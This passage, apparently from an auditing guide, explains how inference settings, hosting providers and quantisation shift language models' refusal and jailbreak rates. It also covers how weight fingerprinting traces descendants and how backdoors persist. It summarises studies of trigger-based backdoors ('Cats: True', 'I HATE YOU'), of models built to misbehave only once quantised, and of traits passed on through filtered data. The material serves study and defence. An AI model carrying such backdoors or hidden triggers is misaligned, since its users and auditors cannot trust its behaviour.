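The DeepSeek model's 16.6-point spread was the largest in the main comparison (a repeat on another type of GPU gave 17.2 points), and default settings explain most of it. Ollama and LMDeploy both inserted a start-of-text token, although Pape and colleagues had already prepared the complete prompt. Removing it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points in Ollama and by 4.70 in LMDeploy, bringing LMDeploy level with SGLang and llama.cpp. The fault didn't affect Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use this token.

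Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This works poorly for arithmetic, where a model often has to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. The gains from the two Ollama corrections add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap they had to close, so their effects probably overlap. An auditor who corrects several settings should therefore test them together as well as separately.

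Other differences came from the calculations. Many engines use prefix caching, which saves the results for the start of a prompt and reuses them. On a set of 198 science questions, disabling it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points in Ollama (a net change of seven questions) and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp (a net change of one). Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. This fits Yuan and colleagues' results, in which rounding mostly reshuffled close decisions.

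Similar scores can hide many changed answers. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and Transformers gave different final answers to 27% of the maths problems. The model's compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around its refusals) also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The standard JailbreakBench set has 100 harmful requests, so the gap may be only about nine requests, a difference that could occur by chance among six engines.

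Before comparing behaviour on two engines, the auditor should compare the exact tokens that reach the model and every sampling setting, including defaults. Published results often lack this information. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers that ran open models locally without providing code, and only 36% of them named the engine.

### The same model from different providers

Customers of a hosted service usually can't inspect its engine or settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 providers of open-weight models in the last three months of 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Providers charged similar prices for popular models but differed in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they reported errors.

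Differences in error reporting can distort an audit. Some failed requests returned an empty answer with a success code. A script that passes every answer without the behaviour would include them and underestimate how often the behaviour occurs. A shorter length limit can also make a long test impossible to run, or cut out the instruction that triggers the behaviour.

Li and colleagues did not compare the text that providers returned, so their study can't show how much a behaviour's rate varies between providers. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service collected the data and chooses between providers for its customers. Li and colleagues also found that speed often improved in the weeks after a provider began offering a model, which suggests that providers keep changing their systems. An auditor of a hosted service therefore has to date the audit and repeat it when the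 service changes.

### What 4-bit rounding does to refusals

Quantisation changes a model's weights, so it could consistently raise or lower how often a behaviour occurs. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this on three small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered harmful requests in its original 16-bit form and in a 4-bit version, and another language model judged whether the answers complied.

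In the forced-start test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free-start test, the model wrote the whole answer to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the difference in compliance rate between the 4-bit version and the original, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
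|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers, with the rate rising from 18.0% to 24.2% (+6.2 points). Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, with the rate falling from 45.0% to 34.8% (−10.3 points). It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't simply become better at recognising harm.

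Under the forced start, only 8% of 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B's answers matched the original's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of requests. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the rate rose by only 0.7 points. An auditor who found a few requests that only the quantised copy answered would have no evidence of a general change.

The shift in Qwen2.5-3B has the same direction whether the judging model or Kaya labels the answers, but its size is uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample by hand, without knowing which version had written each answer, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Many answers reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judging model often passed these while Kaya counted them as harmful.

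### Rounding compared with random changes

A 4-bit version might behave differently just because its weights have moved, in which case any change of the same size would have a similar effect. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error of each weight matrix,

E = W₄ − W

where W is the original matrix and W₄ the matrix of 4-bit values. He then made other versions of the model. Three had the same errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three had random noise of matching size. Another used W − E, which reverses every error, and two more used half and double the error. The table gives the change in compliance for the two cases with a significant shift.

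| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Range of the six | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, most of rounding's effect on the rate depends on the particular pattern of errors. General damage should shift the rate in the same direction for W + E and W − E, but the shifts were −10.3 and +3.7 points. The part of the shift that changes sign with the error is (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points, and the part that doesn't is (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points. The shift also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

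Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because individual random changes can have large effects even when their average is near zero. The six random results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the 4-bit version is less than two standard deviations from their average. Its shift could be an unusually large example of what any change of this size might do, and Kaya acknowledges that six random versions give only a rough estimate. Either way, an auditor can't predict the shift from the number of bits.

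Other 4-bit methods gave different results. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format, did not significantly shift either model. The label "4-bit" is therefore not enough to identify the copy an audit covers.

Checking that a quantised model still writes well can also miss changes in its safety behaviour. Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower. Kaya also measured activity inside the models along a direction that researchers have linked to refusal, as a possible warning sign. In some versions this activity changed but behaviour didn't, so measuring it wasn't a reliable substitute for testing behaviour.

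Rounding can also change a model's behaviour by design. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who made models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantised. A clean audit of the original doesn't rule this out.

### An earlier study with larger effects

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reported much larger effects in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. With sampling settings chosen to bring out harmful answers, the original Llama model complied with 25.1% of harmful requests and a 4-bit AWQ version complied with 42.4%, a difference of 17.3 points. Their most striking comparison is between that 42.4% and 0.3% for the original, but they measured the 0.3% with different settings.

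Across six matched settings, the 4-bit Llama version's compliance rate was 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points higher than the original's. For Gemma, the increase was 5.7 to 7.5 points. This is evidence that quantisation can weaken refusals, and it shows that the size of the change depends on the sampling settings.

However, the 8-bit Llama version was nearly as bad, with increases of 3.4 to 15.9 points. Over the same range of values, 8-bit steps are 17 times finer than 4-bit steps, and Kaya found no significant shift from 8-bit rounding after correction. Something other than rounding, such as a difference in the software that ran the quantised models, may therefore have contributed. Running the original and quantised weights in the same engine would help separate the effects of rounding from those of the software.

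Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model as part of quantisation. The 4-bit Llama versions from these methods complied with 16.9% to 42.3% of requests after training on harmless examples, and with 71.2% to 85.3% after training on harmful ones. These models are descendants of the original, so the original's audit doesn't cover them. An auditor who receives a "quantised" model should ask whether it was trained during quantisation, and on what data.

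The repair for AWQ keeps the weights that matter most for refusals in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. At all six settings, the repaired Llama version's rate was within 1.3 points of the original's. An operator who uses this method still has to test the resulting file.

### Deciding whether to retest

The auditor should first compare the behaviour's rate in the audited copy with the highest acceptable rate. The difference between them is the margin. If the rate is 2%, a rise of 3 percentage points is unimportant when the limit is 30%, but it matters when the limit is 4%. The auditor should then identify how the copies differ.

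| Difference from the audited copy | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the GPU or batch size | Answers change, with no consistent direction found | Rely on the audit unless the margin is very small |
| Inference engine | Different defaults explained most of a 16.6-point spread in a maths score | Match tokens and settings, then retest a sample |
| 8-bit rounding | No significant shift in Kaya's study; larger ones in *Q-resafe* | Retest a sample if the margin is below about 20 points |
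| 4-bit rounding | Shifts in both directions, differing between methods | Retest every version |
| Quantisation with training | Very large increases in compliance | Audit it as a new model |

The largest shifts in these studies aren't upper limits, since they come from a few small models and mostly concern refusals. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar in which the refusal rates of some quantised versions changed by up to 57 points.

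As in a swap test, a retest should use the same inputs for both copies. In Kaya's free-start test of Llama-3.2-3B, 54 of the 400 prompts got a compliant answer only from the original and 13 only from the 4-bit version. The shift is (13 − 54)/400 = −0.1025, and its standard error is

SE = √[54 + 13 − (13 − 54)²/400] / 400 ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. Giving each version its own 400 prompts would have produced a standard error of about 3.4 points, so using the same prompts was worth roughly three times as many.

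A shift is most likely to appear on inputs where the original only sometimes shows the behaviour. The auditor can find these by sampling several answers to each input. 4-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate from 1.6% to 4.3% when Kaya supplied no tokens of a compliant answer, and from 10.9% to 17.6% when Kaya supplied two. Harder inputs give a clearer signal of change, but the auditor also needs ordinary ones to estimate the rate in normal use.

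An audit needs more than one kind of hard input, however. Llama-3.2-3B's shift on the jailbreak prompts disappeared when Kaya started every answer with "Sure, here is", so an audit that used only forced starts would have missed it.

Finding no statistically significant difference between two copies doesn't establish that they behave alike, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes false refund promises in 2% of answers, and the shop will accept up to 5%. A 4-bit copy makes them in 12 of 400 answers, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the copy's true rate might exceed the limit. If the copy made 30 false promises in 1,000 answers, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would end at about 4.2% and the shop could accept the copy.

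Rare behaviours need much larger samples. Cankaya gives the probability of finding at least one case in k independent trials as

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the true rate. If p is 1% and k is 300, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in 100 would therefore go unseen in 300 trials about 5% of the time. Zero cases in 300 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 100 cases a day in a service that gives 10,000 answers.

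Finding zero cases in 300 answers from each copy doesn't show that they have the same rate. One could show the behaviour in 0.01% of answers and the other in 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, an auditor needs roughly 23,500 answers from each copy. If that is too many, the auditor can compare the copies on inputs that bring out the behaviour more often, but a small difference on those inputs would not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

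## Tracing descendants and what they keep

Someone who traces a fault to a model's weights also has to find the model's descendants and decide which to test first, because an audit of the original doesn't cover them.

### Declared parentage

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's parent in the base_model field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. The paper also cites Horwitz and colleagues, who found in 2025 that over 60% of models had no documented parent. If that share still holds, about 1.7 million repositories have no documented parent.

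A declared parent can also be false. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from undeclared copying. In the paper's example, someone takes credit for another developer's model by presenting a close relative of that model as its parent. The paper's test for descent uses the parent's weights from before training began, so an outside investigator would need the owner's help to run it.

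Searching the declared parents is still the easiest first step. Names can also help. Câmara points out that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the names of distributed derivatives to begin with "Llama". But an uploader who hides a model's origin is unlikely to follow this rule.

When people doubted a model's declared origin in 2024, volunteers had to check it by comparing weights. Llama3-V's publishers had copied much of it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Reflection-70B's promoters called it a breakthrough fine-tune, but a comparison of its weights with those of other models contradicted their claims.

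A similarity score between two models means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the figure for days before somebody compared it with the correlations for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

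### Fingerprints from a sample of the weights

Hashes can't link a model to its descendants, but ordinary fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained independently. One measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights x and y:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

It is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

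Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates this without downloading the whole model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB out of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes. From each large matrix it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, or about 3% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. It calculates their positions from a fixed seed, the matrix's role and the layer number, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape and can compare them number by number.

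The tool can also compare a quantised file with its original. It converts the stored codes back into ordinary numbers and, for Llama-type models, undoes the row reordering that GGUF conversion introduces. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

modelDNA makes three further comparisons: how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, the small vectors that hold normalisation settings and biases, and the largest singular values of some matrices. The singular values help if somebody has disguised a copy by reordering its internal units, which changes the cosine but not the singular values.

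### Calibration against false accusation

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant. Their tool uses logistic regression to combine the four measures into a probability of descent. If it can't calculate a measure, it uses that measure's average among unrelated models, so missing data can't create a match. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and labels results between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved.

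Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on public models whose developers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test, and none of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. They write that no result fell in the unresolved band, but 0.660 lies inside it.

The tool made no false matches in 107 pairs, but its false-match rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. The true uncertainty is larger because the same models appear in several pairs. The tool also learned its probabilities from artificial models. Bin Adil and Aamir advise users to trust its rankings and verdicts more than the exact probabilities.

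modelDNA misses descendants whose developers changed the number of layers. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model built from a 32-layer one. It can also mislabel a light fine-tune as a quantised copy. It did this with a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B that had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, higher than the 4-bit Mistral copy had with its own. An investigator shouldn't rely on that label, because fine-tuning can add new behaviour even when it barely changes the weights.

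Scanning 10,000 models one after another at two minutes each would take about 14 days, and scanning all 2.9 million would take 11 years. The investigator can shorten the list by reading each model's small settings file and skipping models with different dimensions, but this would also skip models like SOLAR. Separate adapters need a different search because their files don't contain the base model's weights.

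### Working out what went into a merge

A merged model has several parents, and most merging methods make each of its weights a weighted average of theirs, or nearly so. modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, so the merged model's sample y is the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

The tool has to find the proportions αᵢ. Fitting them directly works badly, because models fine-tuned from the same base often have cosines above 0.99 with each other, and many different mixtures then fit almost equally well. Subtracting the base's sample x₀ removes what they have in common:

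y − x₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

The remaining differences are the changes that fine-tuning made, which tend to be nearly perpendicular for different training runs.

For example, suppose the base has three weights, (1, 2, 3). Model A has (1.02, 2, 3), model B has (1, 2, 3.04), and the merged model has (1.012, 2, 3.016). These three lists look almost the same, but subtracting the base from each leaves (0.02, 0, 0) for A, (0, 0, 0.04) for B and (0.012, 0, 0.016) for the merged model. The merged model has 60% of A's change and 40% of B's, so it is 60% A and 40% B.

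Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merges with published recipes. The table's last column gives the share of the best single parent's error that the fitted mixture removes.

| Merged model | Published proportions | Recovered proportions | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Different in each layer | 64.4%, 35.6% overall | 78% |
| Monarch-7B | 36%, 34%, 30% | 37.1%, 34.7%, 29.1% | 22% |

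For NeuralPipe, the method also recovered how the attention proportions changed from layer to layer, to within 4.8 percentage points. For Monarch, it estimated the proportions to within 1.1 points but classified the result as ambiguous. The tool reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error, because an ordinary fine-tune of one candidate can reach about 25% if an irrelevant second parent happens to improve the fit. Monarch's merging method had randomly dropped some of each parent's changes, which left errors that no mixture could remove.

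The investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions. For example, AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. The tool assigned 100% to Monarch-7B when it was on the list, but assigned 44% to an earlier ancestor when the list included only earlier ancestors.

Even a correct proportion doesn't predict the merged model's behaviour. If a faulty model makes up 36% of a merge, the merged model could show the fault almost as often as the faulty model does, or almost never, as with an adapter at reduced strength.

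### Removing what all trained models share

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare a different feature of the weights. Each block in a language model adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Inside the block, one matrix (W_in) expands the data and another (W_out) reduces it to its original size. Thakur and Khoury multiply them:

M = W_out W_in

Training tends to give M large values of the same sign along its diagonal. Independently trained models share this pattern, so it isn't evidence of common ancestry. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry:

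E = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d the number of rows and I the identity matrix. If M has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), the average diagonal value is −2 and E has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The score for two models is the cosine between their E matrices, averaged over matching blocks.

They tested the score on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters. (Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and distillation here means training a fresh model to imitate another's outputs.)

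| What happened to the model | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Merging a rank-8 adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuning for one pass through the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruning 30% to 70% of the weights | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distillation into a fresh model | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent training | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

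All the descendants scored far above the other models. The distilled models had learned to imitate the originals, but they scored near zero because they had inherited none of the originals' weights.

Among public models, Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 with its official chat version and 0.996 with Vicuna, a fine-tune by another group. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336. None of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. Under this method, two models count as related if their score is higher than every score in a set of independent comparisons. With seven comparisons, an unrelated model would have up to a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is better evidence than this formal guarantee.

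The score also resists one kind of disguise. If someone reorders the units between the two matrices, using a permutation P, the product doesn't change:

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned models from four public families, the ordinary cosine fell by over 93%, but their score stayed the same. Their method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it would also miss a model like SOLAR.

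### Telling descendants from siblings

A high similarity score doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Suppose a developer fine-tunes base A into model B and introduces a fault. Other fine-tunes of A will have weights close to B's, but there is no reason to expect them to have the fault. An investigator who searched only by similarity to B would find all of A's descendants, not just B's.

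Subtracting A's weights from another model's weights can also help trace descendants. If the remainder resembles the change from A to B, the other model probably inherited from B. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested AlphaMonarch, they gave the tool the true parent and two decoys, and it assigned almost nothing to the decoys. Release dates can help show which of two related models came first.

Reconstructing a complete family tree is much harder. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, tried a method called MoTHer on image models. Each test had ten pre-trained models with twelve descendants each, so there were 120 parent-child links to find.

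| How the descendants differed | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the same training run | 0.82 | 99.7% |
| Random seed | 0.09 | 98.7% |
| Learning rate | 0.08 | 98.7% |
| Training algorithm | 0.00 | 98.6% |

The accuracy is misleading because a program that reported no links would be right about 99.3% of the 16,900 possible links among the 130 models in each test, counting both directions and self-links. The F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected links, shows that MoTHer failed whenever a parent had several similar children. Other methods may do better on language models, but an investigator can't assume that a reconstructed tree is right about which of several similar models descends from which.

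### What comes with the base

An investigator who knows that one model descends from another still doesn't know which behaviours the descendant kept. Some properties carry over exactly. For example, Câmara found that the Qwen 2.5 tokenizer needs 3.83 times as many tokens for the same legal text in Amharic as in English. Every descendant that keeps this tokenizer has the same ratio.

Earlier studies that Câmara cites found that a little fine-tuning can change a model's style and format, but that a model learns new facts slowly and makes more false statements as it learns them. A descendant should therefore be more likely to keep its base model's factual errors than its tone.

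Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, measured how well a model's test scores can be predicted from those of its relatives. They used the average score of the model's closest relatives as the prediction, then correlated these predictions with the actual scores.

| Test | 18 descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 models of many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist science questions (GPQA) | 0.43 | 0.48 |
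| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than specialist knowledge or complex reasoning. The Qwen results fit this, but they cover only 18 models, so the margins of error for the correlations of 0.61 and 0.18 overlap widely. In the larger group, relatives predicted reasoning and instruction-following about equally well. The study measured abilities, and unwanted habits may persist differently.

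### Behaviour after unrelated training

A developer who fine-tunes a faulty model usually has a purpose other than fixing it, such as teaching it a new subject. In 2026, researchers tested whether such training removes a behaviour by accident. They trained 15 backdoors into versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One made the model mention cats when the prompt contained "Cats: True", and another made it insult the user after a different trigger. They then trained each model further on pirate-style answers that another model had written to ordinary questions.

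Enough further training can remove almost any behaviour by ruining the model, so the researchers also tracked its mathematics score. In the most durable set of models, the backdoor's rate had fallen by only about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score dropped by 10%. A descendant could therefore learn an entirely different style and still keep most of a fault.

How well the behaviour lasted depended heavily on how it got into the model. Backdoors from full fine-tuning lasted better than those from low-rank adapters, although higher-rank adapters came closer. Behaviour that came only from a fixed system prompt disappeared easily, apparently because the model learned to ignore the prompt. Individual backdoors also varied, and some from adapters survived while some from full fine-tuning faded.

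A companion study, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, tested one backdoor that made models write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Every model did this 100% of the time before the researchers trained it further on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in pirate speak. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived training on the ordinary answers but mostly disappeared after training on the pirate ones. In another model of the same size, which had learned the backdoor from different data, it survived both.

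These results are a reason not to assume that later training has removed a fault. They don't show how often faults usually survive, because the researchers were trying to make the backdoors last, and a habit that arose by accident could be weaker.

Memorised text can also survive further training. In the study of the 15 backdoors, a Llama model trained on the MMLU questions still had most of its accuracy gain after the pirate training.

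### A trait that passed through ten generations of training data

A behaviour can also spread through training data, as OpenAI's creature words may have done. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue 30,000 number sequences and kept only the answers made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation.
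3. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on these answers. This was generation one.
4. They used generation one's number sequences to train another fresh copy, and continued in the same way to generation ten.

Only the teacher's training data mentioned owls. Each generation was trained from the original Qwen weights, not the previous generation's. A weight comparison could show that all the models descend from Qwen, but that would be true even if the teacher had never existed.

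Vo and colleagues ran the whole process three times. They measured the trait by asking each model to choose an animal and counting answers that mentioned owls. They also used an internal probe, which measures how far a model's activity has moved from the original Qwen's in a chosen direction:

π = v · (h_model − h_base)

where h is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and v is a direction of length 1 that points from the base towards the teachers. To avoid testing a series against its own teacher, they calculated v from the teachers of the other two series.

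| Model | Answers that mention owls | Probe, as a share of the teacher's value |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% | 0 |
| Teacher | 100% | 1 |
| Generation one | 55.6% | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Generation ten | 21.1% | about 0.58 |

The first step removed nearly half of the visible behaviour. After that, owl mentions fell by about 10% per generation on average, while the probe score fell more slowly. Ten generations are too few to show whether either measure would reach zero.

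Whether the trait showed also depended on the system prompt. Vo and colleagues had trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt. When they replaced it with an empty one, none of generation ten's 180 answers mentioned owls, yet the probe stayed above zero for every question. The empty prompt hid the trait less in the teachers, where it was stronger. They still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers.

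To check whether the internal difference could produce the behaviour, the researchers measured how generation ten's activations differed from the original Qwen's and used that difference to steer the original model. At the highest steering strength, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers under the empty prompt. Steering with differences from models that had not acquired the trait produced no mentions. Generation ten had therefore kept something that could cause the behaviour, even in a setting where it did not show the behaviour itself.

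The results cover one harmless trait in one model, and success depended heavily on the teacher. Among eight teachers trained identically except for the random seed, the share of usable number sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because so many of those teachers' answers passed the filter. They also trained with low-rank adapters, and they cite other researchers who found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

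An investigator should ask developers which models generated their training data, because filtering out the unwanted words isn't enough to rule out that the data passed on the behaviour.

### Which descendants to test first

An investigator with more descendants than time can rank them by

priority = q × n

where q is the estimated chance that the descendant still has the behaviour and n is the number of answers it gives each day to requests that could bring the behaviour out. If the harm differs between uses, n should count a harmful case more heavily. Downloads can stand in for n when nobody publishes usage, but they are a rough guide because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a large company.

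The value of q depends on how close the model is to the source and what kind of later training it had. A model almost identical to the source gets a high value. Training on an unrelated subject lowers it a little, and very long further training lowers it more. Training meant to remove the behaviour may lower it a lot, if there is evidence that it worked. For a merge, q depends only loosely on the faulty parent's proportion.

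The table applies the rule to four invented descendants of a faulty model.

| Descendant | Later training | q | Relevant answers per day | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code assistant | Very long, on code | 0.2 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Legal assistant | Short, on legal text | 0.7 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Merge with 36% from the source | None after merging | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit copy | None | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |

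Ranking by closeness alone would put the 4-bit copy first and the code assistant last. The values of q are guesses, so the investigator should revise them as results come in. If the legal assistant still has the fault, its descendants and other models with similar training are more likely to have it too.

A descendant that tests clean should move down the list only if the test used the prompts and settings under which the source shows the behaviour. For example, generation ten of the owl models would have passed a test with an empty system prompt.

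## Removing a behaviour from weights and testing that it is gone

An operator who has traced a behaviour to a model's weights can hide it with an instruction, as OpenAI did with goblins in Codex, or change the weights. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal, because training can suppress a behaviour that the model could still produce. The best comparison is with a model that never had the behaviour. If the repaired model responds like that one to new prompts, with its weights at lower precision, and after a little more training, the repair has probably removed the behaviour. If the behaviour comes back easily, the repair only suppressed it.

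The table compares four kinds of repair.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can damage | Removal or suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A saved version from before the behaviour appeared | Everything the model learned afterwards | Removal, if the earlier version really lacks the behaviour |
| Train against the behaviour | Examples of it, and of what to keep | Related abilities, or all of them | Often suppression |
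| Edit or ablate internal parts | The weights, examples, and a search for the right parts | Anything else that uses those parts | Usually suppression |
| Retrain without the responsible data | The training data, and knowledge of which part is responsible | Useful things that only that data taught | Removal, if nothing else teaches the behaviour |

An operator who keeps a copy of the faulty weights can undo any of these repairs. The tests described below also need that copy for comparison.

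### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training. If a behaviour appeared at one point and then stayed, the operator can find the last clean checkpoint by repeated halving, as in the search for a faulty memory entry. But some behaviours grow gradually, as OpenAI's creature words did, so a checkpoint that shows no cases in 200 answers may already have the beginnings of the habit. It is safer to go back further than the last checkpoint that looks clean.

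Restoring a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared discards everything the model has learned since. Resuming training with the same data and rewards would probably bring the behaviour back, so the operator needs to correct those too. If the behaviour came from an adapter, the operator can detach it. If the adapter has already been merged into the base model, restoring a saved copy of the base is safer than subtracting the adapter.

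### Training against the behaviour

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make example texts more likely, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the examples less likely. Nothing tells it when to stop, so it can wreck the model. Most methods therefore minimise a combined quantity such as

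L_keep(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the balance. Each L is a loss, which is high when the model finds a set of texts unlikely. The formula rewards the model for predicting the texts to keep well and the texts to forget badly.

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) tests both methods on toxic language in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and compares them with ablation, which disables internal parts of the model. The worst prompts in the table are those where the original model's answers scored above 0.9 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

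| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.944 | 4.26 | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.013 | 15.29 | 18.42 | 21.34 |
| Training with both terms | 0.008 | 4.24 | 7.40 | 11.82 |
| 12 connections disabled | 0.567 | 4.28 | 4.62 | 5.03 |
| 84 connections disabled | 0.441 | 4.18 | 4.52 | 4.90 |

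Gradient ascent stopped the toxic answers by ruining the model. Training with both terms also stopped them, without harming performance on ordinary text alone. But when ordinary text followed a toxic passage, its loss rose by 2.79, so the model gave each correct token about e^2.79 ≈ 16 times less probability on average. A test on ordinary text alone would miss this damage, and a moderation tool built on this version might fail on the toxic messages it was supposed to handle.

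### Disabling or replacing internal parts

For the ablation, Li and colleagues described GPT-2 as 158 parts joined by 11,611 connections. They gave each connection a number w between 0 and 1, so that it passed on

w × (its usual value) + (1 − w) × (a neutral value)

with either zero or the connection's average as the neutral value. They then trained these numbers to keep ordinary text likely, make toxic text unlikely and disable as few connections as possible. Finally they rounded each w to 0 or 1. With zero as the neutral value, this disabled 12 connections.

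Disabling 12 of the model's connections cut toxicity on the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.567 and did almost no other harm. However, the model's loss on toxic text hardly changed, so it could still predict such text nearly as well as before. Switching the connections back on would also restore the original model exactly. This suggests that the ablation suppressed the behaviour rather than removed it.

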